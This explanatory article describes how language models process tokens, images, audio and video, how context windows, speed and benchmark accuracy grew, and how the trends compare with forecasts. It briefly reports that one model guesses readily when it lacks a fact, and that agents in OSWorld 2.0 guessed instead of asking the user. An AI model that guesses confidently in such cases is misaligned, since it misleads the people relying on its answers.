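# Rapid gains in large language models: input types, context length, speed and accuracy, and how well they were forecast

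## How a language model reads an input and produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. It calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, adds one piece, and repeats both steps until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models that their developers have trained to continue a question with a reply.

The US company OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Compared with GPT-3, such models accept inputs hundreds of times longer, take images as well as text, write faster and make fewer mistakes. Experts and professional forecasters published predictions about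 several of these gains, and many of those predictions were too low or too high.

To understand the gains, suppose a user pastes in a 12,000-word lease and asks when it ends.

### Tokens

Before the model runs, a small program called a tokenizer splits the lease and the question into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token can be a single character such as "z" or a whole word such as "cat", and long words are split into several tokens. Google estimates that 100 tokens equal 60 to 80 English words for its Gemini models, so the lease is between about 15,000 and 20,000 tokens long. At the usual average of three quarters of a word per token, it is 16,000 tokens long.

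The tokenizer can only use tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Google's *Gemma 4 31B*, the public description of a model that anyone can download, gives a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. Each entry has its own vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and from this point on the model calculates only with these vectors. (Images and sound also become vectors of this kind, which is why the same machinery can process them.)

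### Attention

A token's meaning depends on other tokens. If a lease runs "for five years from that date", "that date" is unclear without the date, which may appear several pages earlier. A model uses an operation called attention to weigh earlier tokens as it processes each token.

For every token, the model calculates three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query encodes what kind of information would be relevant at this position, the key encodes what kind of information the token can supply, and the value holds the information itself. The model compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including the current one. Each comparison yields a score, and a formula turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

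weight of token j for token i = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here q and k are the query and key vectors, d is the number of entries in each, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens m from the first to the i-th. If there were only three tokens, and their scores after the division by √d were 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model then adds up the value vectors in these proportions. In the lease, a high weight on the earlier date carries its content into the vector for "that date".

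One such operation can do little on its own, so models run many side by side and stack the results in layers, with a further calculation on each token between rounds of attention. Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers and 30.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the model calculates its queries, keys, values and all other results.

Doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. For an input of n tokens, each attention operation requires n(n+1)/2 comparisons, which is about 2 million for 2,048 tokens, 128 million for the lease and 500 billion for a million tokens. Developers have found ways to avoid part of this work. In some layers of Gemma 4 31B, for example, attention covers only the most recent 1,024 tokens.

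### Prefill, decode and the key-value cache

The model answers in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole input. All 16,000 tokens of the lease are available from the start, so the chips can work on many of them at once. Prefill ends with a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a formula like the one above turns these scores into probabilities for the first token of the answer.

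The software then picks a token, either by always taking the most probable one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls this. At zero the software always picks the most probable token, and higher values give less probable tokens a greater chance. For speed tests, Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* uses a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) and zero for others, unless the developer specifies otherwise. Random drawing is one reason the same question can produce different answers.

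In the second stage, decode, the model runs the token that the software has just picked through all the layers and computes probabilities for the next one. An answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 such rounds, and in the basic procedure they cannot run at the same time because each round needs the result of the one before. This is why a model may read thousands of tokens in the time it needs to write a few dozen. Decode stops when the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer or when the answer reaches a length limit.

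Each round of decode needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. These do not change once the model has calculated them, because a token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. The system therefore stores them in a key-value cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the entire lease again for every token of the answer, so 300 tokens of output would require running about 4.8 million tokens through the layers instead of about 16,300. The cache takes up more memory with every token, which became one of the main obstacles to longer inputs.

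Providers can also keep the cache for a while after the answer is complete, so a second question about the same lease does not require prefilling it again. This saves computation, so cached input is priced lower. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 for a million input tokens when the model has to process them afresh and $0.20 when they come from a cache.

### Training and inference

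The steps described so far are inference, the use of a finished model. The parameters stay fixed throughout, so they store nothing from the lease. Training, which happens earlier, sets the parameters.

In the main phase of training, the model predicts each token in a text from the ones before it. Training software compares the prediction with the token that follows and calculates a penalty, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 0.5 produces a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 only 0.11. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Further phases train the model to follow instructions and, increasingly, to solve problems whose answers a program can check.

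A model's built-in knowledge therefore stops at some date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model whose knowledge stops at 30 April 2026, although OpenAI released it only in September. Anything more recent has to be in the input, as does anything private, such as the lease.

The distinction also matters for explaining progress, because developers can make gains by training a better model or by finding a better way to run the one they have. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode that runs the same model but speeds up token generation by up to 2.5 times, at twice the price.

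### Modalities, context window, speed and accuracy

A modality is a type of input, such as text, image, sound or video. Modalities have no unit of measurement, so they are counted or listed. All current Claude models accept text and images, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. Google's *Gemini models* lists text, images, video, audio and PDF files as inputs for Gemini 3 Pro. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, a software directory entry that cites Google's documentation, gives the same list for a November 2026 model. Larger models do not necessarily accept more types of input. In the Gemma 4 family, the three smaller models accept audio, but the largest, with 30.7 billion parameters, accepts only text and images.

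The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* estimates that a window of a million tokens corresponds to about 1,500 A4 pages. Input and output usually share this space. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill at most 922,000 and the output at most 128,000.

Two figures describe a model's speed. Time to first token is the number of seconds between sending the request and receiving the first token of output, and it depends heavily on prefill. Output speed is the number of tokens per second that one user receives once the output has begun, and it depends on decode. A reasoning model's first tokens may belong to its intermediate steps rather than its answer, so Artificial Analysis also reports the time to the first *answer* token.

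Artificial Analysis changed how it calculates output speed on 3 November 2026, so its earlier and later figures are not directly comparable. It now divides the output by the full duration of the request, including the initial wait. If a model takes 10 seconds to start and then produces 1,000 tokens in another 10, its speed is 50 tokens per second by this method and 100 by the usual one, which excludes the wait. The company also now uses each provider's own token count instead of applying one tokenizer to all models. Tokenizers differ, so the same number of tokens per second may represent slightly more text from one model than from another.

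Accuracy is the share of tasks a model gets right on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. It is normally a percentage and means little without the name of the benchmark. Anthropic reports 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work. Some organisations combine several benchmarks into an index, which is convenient, but the score then depends on which tests the index currently includes. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and about 57 on version 5, although the model had not changed.

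The table compares GPT-3 and GPT-4 with Claude Fable 5.2. The context window sizes for the two older models come from Rickard's *The Context Length Observation*. Fable 5.2's speed comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, which covers the model at its highest effort setting, and its other figures come from Anthropic. Humanity's Last Exam tests reasoning across many disciplines. Four cells are empty because neither this exam nor the November 2026 method of measuring speed existed when OpenAI released GPT-3 and GPT-4.

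| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modalities accepted | text | text, images | text, images |
| Context window, in tokens | 2,048 | 8,192 at first, later up to 128,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Output speed, in tokens per second, initial wait included | | | 103 |
| Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | | | 74.2% |

The lease is 16,000 tokens long, which is nearly eight times the context window of GPT-3 and about twice that of the first GPT-4. It takes up less than 2% of Claude Fable 5.2's window.

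### Why a gain in one is not a gain in the others

The figures do not support treating these four quantities as measures of a single underlying quality, "how good the model is". Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, accepts the same modalities as Fable 5.2 and has the same million-token window, but Artificial Analysis scores it at 36 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2.

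A model may use an input poorly even if the input fits in its context window. Rickard notes that early models with long windows had trouble with material in the middle. The attention formula may partly explain why. The weights always add up to one, so a longer input divides the same total among more tokens, and the sentence that contains the end date of the lease may receive too little of it.

Two models that accept the same type of input can differ in how well they interpret it. Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, both accept images, but Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on Chartography, a test of reading charts, while Fable 5.1 scored 44.8%.

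Speed and accuracy are even less closely tied, since a wrong token takes just as long to produce as a right one. In July 2026, the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* was Mercury 2, at 939 tokens per second, while Claude Opus 5 had the highest intelligence score. Improving accuracy can also make a model slower to answer. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 leads the 74 models in its comparison group on the Intelligence Index, but a user waits an average of 232 seconds for the first token of the answer. At 103 tokens per second, the model could produce nearly 24,000 tokens of intermediate steps in that time, considerably more text than the lease.

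Artificial Analysis found that only Fable 5.2 surpassed GPT-6.2 Astra in factual knowledge. But GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% on its measure of how readily a model guesses when it does not have the correct answer. Decoding makes such guesses easy because it produces a next token whether or not the model has the relevant fact. A model answers "I don't know" only if training has made those words the likely continuation.

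A high benchmark score also does not mean that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two ranked highest on Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard that Epoch applies to its employees.

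## How models came to accept images, sound and video

If the tenant photographs a page of the lease instead of pasting in its text, the model has to convert the photo into a series of vectors of the same size as those for words. Models usually handle sound and video the same way. They differ in how they do the conversion and in how many tokens they use for each image or second of sound or video.

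### From pixels to tokens

The usual method of feeding an image to a model comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). Software cuts the image into square patches and lines them up row by row. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches has 14 patches along each side, or 196 in all. Each patch contains 256 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 768 numbers. A matrix learned in training turns these numbers into one vector, and the software adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. Without the position vector, the model could not distinguish the top of the picture from the bottom.

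The 196 vectors then pass through an encoder, a network with attention layers much like those of a language model. An image has no reading order, so each patch can draw on all the others, not only earlier ones. If the edge of a patch cuts a digit in half, the vector for one half can take in information from the other. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested the method by having it sort images into categories. With enough training data, it did very well compared with convolutional networks, the dominant type until then, and needed substantially less computation to train.

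An encoder trained only to sort images into categories produces vectors that have little connection with language. In 2021 OpenAI trained an encoder called CLIP on 400 million captioned images. The training pushed each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so CLIP's vectors reflect what people write about images.

The vectors from an image encoder must still be converted to suit a particular language model. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, the encoder produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers per image, while the language model uses vectors of 5,120 numbers, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). A small network called a projection converts each image vector to the longer length. The system then places the converted vectors next to the tokens of the question. Unlike word tokens, these vectors do not come from a fixed vocabulary, and their values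 can vary continuously.

Sharper images take more computation to process because doubling the width and height quadruples the number of patches. A full-HD screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels would yield 8,100 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Developers therefore shrink images or merge patches. Google's *Media resolution* lists a default of 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, with other settings from 280 to 2,240. At the default, each token represents about 1,850 pixels of the screenshot, a square about 43 pixels wide. At 2,240 tokens, the setting Google recommends for operating a computer, the square is about 30 pixels wide. A page of 500 words takes about 670 tokens as text and 1,120 as a photo at the default setting.

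### Three ways to combine images and language

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, which joins an already trained image encoder to an already trained language model. The only new part is the projection between them, which was a single matrix in the first version. A matrix that turns 1,024 numbers into 5,120 has about 5.2 million parameters, compared with billions in the language model.

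Training takes two stages, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains in a survey of such models. At first the encoder and the language model stay frozen, and training adjusts only the projection until the language model can reproduce the captions of images. After that, the developers train the projection and parameters of the language model on questions and answers about images. GPT-4 wrote many of these. (It did so without access to the images, working from captions and the coordinates of objects.)

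DeepMind's Flamingo, from 2022, keeps the image out of the text sequence altogether. Its developers took a frozen language model and inserted new layers between the existing ones. These layers perform cross-attention, in which the queries come from the text tokens but the keys and values come from the image. A gate controls how much each new layer contributes:

new vector = old vector + tanh(α) × result of cross-attention

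The parameter α starts at zero, and tanh(0) is zero, so when training begins the model behaves exactly as it did without images. Training then opens the gate as far as the image is useful. Flamingo also condenses each image to 64 vectors, whatever its resolution, which saves computation but discards detail.

Meta trained Chameleon, released in 2024, on mixed sequences of text and images from the outset, rather than adding images to a finished language model. Its tokenizer turns a 512 by 512 pixel image into 1,024 tokens, each chosen from 8,192 image codes. Because these codes are part of the model's vocabulary, it can produce images as well as accept them. However, the codes cannot capture every detail. Meta reported that the tokenizer reproduced images with a lot of text poorly, which would be a serious problem for the photographed lease. Google also trained its Gemini models on text, images,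 sound and video from the start, but it has published much less about how it built them.

It is not certain that mixed training gives better results, despite the companies' enthusiasm for it. Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models from scratch, some with a separate image encoder and some without. The separate encoder had no inherent advantage, and small models did better without one. This comparison does not cover the case where a good language model already exists. In that case, LLaVA's approach is by far the cheapest, and Flamingo's has the advantage that it cannot worsen the model's handling of plain text.

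### Sound, video and the tokens they use

A recording is a long list of air-pressure values, often 16,000 per second. Software first measures the strength of each frequency band in short, overlapping windows. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper measures 80 bands every hundredth of a second. The result is a grid that resembles an image, which an encoder condenses to 50 vectors per second. Google's Gemini currently uses 25 tokens per second of sound, or 90,000 for an hour. A transcript of the same hour, at 150 spoken words a minute, would need only about 12,000. The extra tokens can carry what a transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice, music or a second speaker in the background.

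For video, Gemini models by default take one frame per second, convert it like an image, and add the sound and a timestamp. The current documentation gives 70 tokens per frame by default and 280 at high resolution. An hour therefore comes to:

- 3,600 × (70 + 25) = 342,000 tokens by default
- 3,600 × (280 + 25) = 1,098,000 tokens at high resolution

In its guide to video, Google lists slightly different rates: 66 or 258 tokens per frame and 32 per second for sound, or roughly 100 and 300 per second in total. These would put the hour at about 360,000 or 1,080,000 tokens. A test in October 2026 by APIYI, a reseller of access to AI models, supports the figure of 70. Ten seconds of video used about 713 tokens, close to ten frames at 70 each. (The clip was presumably silent, as sound would have added another 250.)

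Earlier Gemini models used 258 tokens for each video frame, and *How does Gemini process videos?* concluded that slightly less than an hour of video would fit in a window of a million tokens. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported a limit of three hours. Google tripled the length by using about a quarter as many tokens per frame, without needing a longer context window. By default, a video frame now gets one sixteenth as many tokens as a still image. For videos with small text, Google recommends the high setting, which brings the limit back to around an hour.

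Sampling once a second also misses anything that happens between two frames. A more recent option, agentic video understanding, lets the model choose which parts of a video to load, at what frame rate, and whether to use the pictures, the sound or only the transcript. Google says this cuts token use on long videos by up to 88% and improves quality by about 7%. An 88% cut would reduce an hour of video at the default settings to about 41,000 tokens. According to PPC Land, the intended uses include finding split-second events and counting repeated movements. Android Authority reported in September 2026 that the option was available only through Google's services for developers and businesses.

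Many models cannot take long videos as input. NVIDIA's guidance for Gemma 4 31B, the downloadable model, limits video to 60 seconds at one frame per second.

### What companies announced and what people could use

Several of the best-known demonstrations showed abilities that the public got only months later. The table lists the main steps.

| Model and new input | Announced | Available |
|---|---|---|
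| GPT-4: images | March 2023 | paying ChatGPT users from September 2023, developers from November |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro: an hour of video, hours of sound | February 2024 | selected developers at first, open preview from April 2024 |
| GPT-4o: live speech and video | May 2024 | text and images at once, speech for paying users from September, live video from December |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: up to three hours of video | March 2025 | trial version at once, finished version from June |
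| GPT-6 Astra: better use of screenshots | September 2026 | selected organisations at first, paying users within days |
| Gemini 4 Argon: no new type of input | 30 September 2026 | cybersecurity partners at first, everyone from 13 October |

The gap was widest for GPT-4's image input. For half a year, the main way to try it was through Be My Eyes, an app for blind and partially sighted people that had early access. Google's first Gemini video, in December 2023, was misleading in a different way. It appeared to show a spoken conversation about live video, but Google had prompted the model with still images and written text.

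Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT used three models to handle speech. One transcribed the user's words, a second wrote a reply and a third read it aloud, so the model that wrote the reply never received the user's tone of voice. When GPT-4 wrote the reply, the average response time was 5.4 seconds. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to process text, images and sound in a single network and reported an average response time of 0.32 seconds.

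The delays of 2026 are shorter and have little to do with images or sound. Google announced its new model in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), but only a small group of cybersecurity partners had access at first (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post that it was open to everyone. Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, announced on 28 October, also went first to selected cybersecurity defenders. It was still in limited release on 9 November (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

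The number of input types that models accept has stopped growing. Google presented the first Gemini in December 2023 as a model for text, images, sound and video, and it lists the same four, plus PDF files, for its 2026 models. Anthropic added images to Claude in March 2024 and has added neither sound nor video since. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* shows that Google still publishes separate audio models for live conversation and transcription. The gains since 2024 have been in how much material a model can take in and how well it interprets it.

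### Tests of images and video

MMMU-Pro is a widely used test of image understanding. Yue and colleagues developed it in 2024 from MMMU, a collection of about 11,500 university-level questions with diagrams, maps, musical scores, chemical structures and other images. Models could answer some MMMU questions without the image, so MMMU-Pro leaves out questions that text-only models got right. It also offers up to ten answers instead of four, which lowers the score for pure guessing from 25% to about 10%. In half of the test, the model has to read the question itself from a screenshot or photo.

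GPT-4o scored 51.9% on MMMU-Pro in 2024, well below its 69.1% on the original MMMU. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro* reports a new high of 81.0% for that model at the end of 2025. Many questions require specialist knowledge as well as visual perception, so part of this rise probably comes from better knowledge and reasoning.

Older video tests only required a model to name the action in a clip a few seconds long. One of these was Something-Something V2, for which forecasters predicted scores in 2021. Video-MME, from 2024, has 900 videos between 11 seconds and an hour long, with three multiple-choice questions on each. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 75.0% from the pictures alone and 81.3% with subtitles, so the spoken words helped it answer some of the questions. Google reported 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025.

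Video-MMMU, from 2025, tests whether a model can learn from a lecture. It has 300 videos and 900 questions, some on what the video shows, some on whether the model has understood it, and some that apply the lesson to a new problem. For this last group the researchers also compared answers before and after viewing:

knowledge gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (100% − score before)

If a model answers 40% of the problems correctly before the lecture and 55% after it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points still available, so its gain is 25%. Human participants gained 33% and GPT-4o about 16%. On the test as a whole, Gemini 3 Pro later scored 87.6%, against 74.4% for the human experts. A model can get a high overall score because it already knows the subject, so the gain is a better measure of what it learns from watching. The picture in a lecture also changes slowly, which suits a model that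 receives one frame per second.

### Operating a computer from screenshots

OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, tests how well a model can operate a computer using screenshots. The model receives a task and a screenshot, then writes a command, such as a click at certain coordinates or text to type. Software carries out the command and returns a new screenshot. This repeats until the model declares the task finished. A program then checks the state of the computer, for example whether the right file exists with the right contents. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), OSWorld has 369 tasks and covers Ubuntu, Windows and macOS.

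The best model in the original OSWorld study completed 12% of the tasks. The human score, which gentic.news gives as 72.4%, came from students who did not know the software, so it is a modest standard. In July 2025 the OSWorld team released OSWorld-Verified, which fixed more than 300 faults, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

By June 2026, four Claude models scored between 83% and 86% on OSWorld-Verified and GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%, according to figures compiled by R&D World (2026). Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the best system, an agent with additional tools, at 90.2%. The benchmark was close to saturation in 2026, only the year after the AI Futures Project published a forecast for it.

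The tasks were short, however. They took a person about two minutes at the median and a model about 30 steps. XLANG Lab and collaborators therefore built a harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the model has to complete an expense claim by following a tutorial, reading the amount from messy receipts, and searching emails and bank records for the order. It also has to react to a new email that arrives halfway through and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task. If each call returned a screenshot at Google's rate of 2,240 tokens, the images alone would total about 710,000 tokens.

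OSWorld 2.0 has two scores. The partial score gives credit for each of about 27 checkpoints per task, while the strict score counts only tasks that the model completes in full. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, with 54.8% partial and 20.6% strict. Three months later, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Steel's ranking lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial and 41.7% strict. Steel adds that OpenAI used only a subset of the tasks and that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading. Anthropic also reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2, but on yet another version of the benchmark. The improvement since June is therefore large but hard to measure exactly.

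The gap between the two scores also gives some idea of how models fail. If Fable 5.1 missed each checkpoint independently about 22% of the time, it would complete roughly one task in a thousand, but it completed four in ten. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, and it must have done others almost perfectly.

### Failures of simple perception

While scores on university-level questions were rising, *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) tested four leading models on seven visual tasks that a small child could do. These included saying whether two circles touch, counting the points where two lines cross, and naming the letter inside a red oval. The models averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%.

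The researchers trained a very simple classifier on the encoder's output to test whether the encoder was losing details, such as a narrow gap between two circles that falls inside a single patch. The classifier could solve the tasks, so the output contained the necessary information and the language model failed to use it. When the researchers moved the shapes further apart, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. "Blind" is therefore too strong a word for a specific difficulty with shapes that touch, overlap or lie close together.

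ZeroBench, from February 2025, consists of 100 difficult visual puzzles that often require a model to find many small details and calculate with them. All 20 models in the original study scored zero. The creators had chosen questions that the models of the time could not answer, so the scores are evidence that such questions were easy to find in early 2025, but not that models failed at most visual tasks. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so neither gives an error rate for 2026.

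Fable 5.2 improved greatly over its predecessor on Chartography, the chart-reading test, but still scored below 75%. Any model that receives only one frame of video per second still has trouble with fast movement, and Google warns of this in its current documentation.

In OSWorld 2.0, the leading models of June 2026 rarely failed at basic control of the screen, but they lost track of conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked the user. Less than 7% of their effort went into finding and fixing their own mistakes. They had the most trouble when they needed information from earlier steps that was no longer on the screen.

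## How context windows grew

An hour of high-resolution video takes more than 500 times as many tokens as GPT-3's context window could hold. Windows were short because the computation for attention grows with the square of the input length, and the memory for the key-value cache grows linearly with it.

### Attention work and cache memory

A model's calculations outside attention handle one token at a time, so attention matters little in short inputs and dominates in long ones. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because its design is public. It has 80 layers, each with 64 attention operations, or heads, running side by side. Its queries, keys and values are vectors of 128 numbers. For each pair of tokens, a head needs about 512 arithmetic operations to compare the vectors and add in the value, which comes to 2.6 million operations across the model.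 The other calculations take about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion per token. For an input of n tokens:

- attention work ≈ 2.6 million × n² ÷ 2
- other work ≈ 140 billion × n

Attention takes as much work as everything else at about 107,000 tokens. For the 16,000-token lease, it adds only 15% to the other work, but at a million tokens it takes more than nine times as much work as everything else.

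The size of the cache follows from what the model stores, which is one key and one value per token for each key-value head in each layer:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 70B has 8 key-value heads and normally uses 2 bytes per number, so one token needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. The cache takes 5.2 GB for the lease and 328 GB for a million tokens. An H100, one of NVIDIA's most widely used AI chips, has 80 GB of memory, so one user's million-token cache would fill more than four of them. The parameters take up another 140 GB, but all users can share those.

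The coding company Magic published a similar calculation in 2024, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Magic calculated that the larger Llama 3.1 405B would need 638 H100s per user for a window of 100 million tokens. The formula gives 645, since that model has 126 layers and the other inputs are the same.

### Saving memory

A straightforward program for attention has an even bigger memory problem than the cache, because it stores the scores for all pairs of tokens in a table before turning them into weights. With a million tokens, the table for a single head would have a trillion entries and take up 2 TB. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, avoids storing the full table by working through it in small blocks that fit into the chip's fastest memory. For each token, it keeps only the largest score so far, a running total of the exponentials and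 a running sum of the weighted values, and it rescales both sums whenever a later block contains a larger score. This gives the same result as the full table and avoids a lot of slow data transfer, but it does not reduce the number of comparisons or the size of the cache.

The cache shrinks if heads share keys and values. In GPT-3, each of the 96 heads in a layer has its own. In Llama 3.1 70B, groups of eight heads share one set, which makes the cache an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek went further with models that store one short vector per token in each layer and recover the keys and values of all heads from it. The table compares these designs at the same input length, with 2 bytes per number.

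| Model | Stored per token in each layer | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 96 keys and 96 values | 4.7 MB | 4,719 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 8 keys and 8 values | 0.33 MB | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | one vector of 576 numbers | 0.07 MB | 70 GB |

DeepSeek-V3's cache for a million tokens would fit on one H100, although the model has nearly ten times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B. Storing each number in one byte would halve all these cache sizes. These savings don't reduce the number of comparisons, so the computation for attention still grows with the square of the context length.

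A cruder way to save memory is to delete old tokens from the cache, but this used to make models produce gibberish. MIT HAN Lab (2025) traced the failure to the loss of the first few tokens. Attention weights must add up to one, and models learn to put unneeded weight on the start of the text. The lab's method, StreamingLLM, therefore permanently keeps the first four tokens along with the most recent ones, and it ran stably over more than 4 million tokens. The model cannot use deleted tokens, which might include the end date of the lease, so this is not a 4-million-token context window. Gemma 4 31B avoids this problem by limiting attention to recent tokens in only some of its layers, which saves work and memory there, while the remaining layers cover the whole input.

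### Positions beyond the training length

Even with enough memory, a model may fail on a long input because no tokens in its training data were that far apart. Many models since 2023 have used rotary position encoding, which splits a query or key of 128 numbers into 64 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters, so the score reflects the distance between the two tokens. The pairs rotate at different speeds, which in Llama 2 (2023) range from less than 0.007 degrees per token to 57 degrees.

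Llama 2 had a window of 4,096 tokens, over which the slowest pair of dimensions turns by only 27 degrees. Over the 16,000-token lease, it would turn by 106 degrees, far more than in training, and the attention scores would become unreliable.

Position interpolation, which researchers at Meta published in June 2023, divides every position by a fixed number. Dividing by four puts the lease's last token at position 4,000, within the range the model was trained on. But the fastest pair then turns only 14 degrees per token, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. After about 1,000 further training steps with position interpolation, models with a window of 2,048 tokens could handle 32,768. YaRN, published a few months later, leaves the fast pairs unchanged, slows the slow ones, and slows those in between by a smaller amount.

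These methods reduce training costs because a developer can train mostly on short texts and lengthen the window at the end. They do not reduce the attention computation or the size of the cache when the model runs.

### Spreading the work or skipping it

Ring Attention (Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel, 2023) divides one long input among many chips. Each chip keeps the queries for its own part of the input and passes its keys and values to the next chip in a ring, until the chips have compared every query with every key it needs. With a million tokens on 64 chips, each chip holds 15,625 tokens and 5.1 GB of Llama 3.1 70B's cache. Adding chips therefore allows a longer window than a single chip could handle, but the total work and memory for a given input stay the same.

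Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons. In the version DeepSeek introduced in September 2025, a small component that needs little compute rates all earlier tokens for relevance, and full attention then covers only the 2,048 rated highest. At the end of a million-token input, full attention makes about one in 490 of the possible comparisons. The rating step still has to cover every pair of tokens, so the work remains quadratic, though from a far lower base. The cache does not shrink. Chen Zhang explains in a blog post on the history of these methods that sparse attention usually keeps the full cache because any earlier token might turn out to be relevant.

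Linear attention can remove both obstacles. Standard attention applies an exponential to each comparison of a query and a key, and this prevents the model from combining the keys in advance. Without the exponential, and leaving out some details, the calculation becomes:

output for token i = qᵢ · (k₁v₁ᵀ + k₂v₂ᵀ + … + kᵢvᵢᵀ)

The sum in brackets is a grid of 128 by 128 numbers. The model adds to it with each new token and can then discard that token's key and value. Computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and memory use stays constant. For each head, the grid takes up as much space as a standard cache of 64 tokens.

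But a grid of 16,384 numbers then has to store information from a million tokens, and details get lost. Developers therefore combine linear and standard attention. *Every Attention Matters* presents Ring-linear-2.0 (unrelated to Ring Attention), a family of models with linear attention in most layers and standard attention in a few. If one layer in eight kept standard attention, the cache would be roughly an eighth of its usual size.

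The start-up Subquadratic applies sparse attention to longer inputs than the large developers accept. On 2 December, its *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a model with a 4-million-token window. According to the company, the work of both attention and selecting relevant tokens grows only in proportion to the input. It puts the saving over full attention in each attention layer at 23 times for 128,000 tokens and 575 times for 4 million. Savant takes 10.28 seconds to produce its first token for a million tokens of input and 45.00 seconds for 4 million. These times fit the claim, since four times the input took 4.4 times as long, and purely quadratic work would have taken 16 times as long. The model can still select tokens from anywhere in the input, so it presumably has to store the keys and values of every token.

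### Epoch AI's trend and what followed

In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows had grown by a factor of 30 per year since mid-2023, with a 90% interval of 10 to 50. From data on 123 models, it selected those whose windows were among the ten longest at release and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length against release date. A straight line on this scale means growth by the same factor each year. The line accounted for 76% of the variation, and the interval came from repeating the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

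The interval is wide because the trend is irregular. Epoch's data start in May 2023, so the first ten models automatically counted among the ten longest, however short their windows. They included versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 with only 4,000 tokens, which makes the trend line steeper. The record grew about 14-fold a year from July 2023, when Claude 2 already had a 100,000-token window, to April 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached 10 million. Most of that growth came early. Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached 2 million by May 2024, and Scout was the only model in the data to exceed that over the following year.

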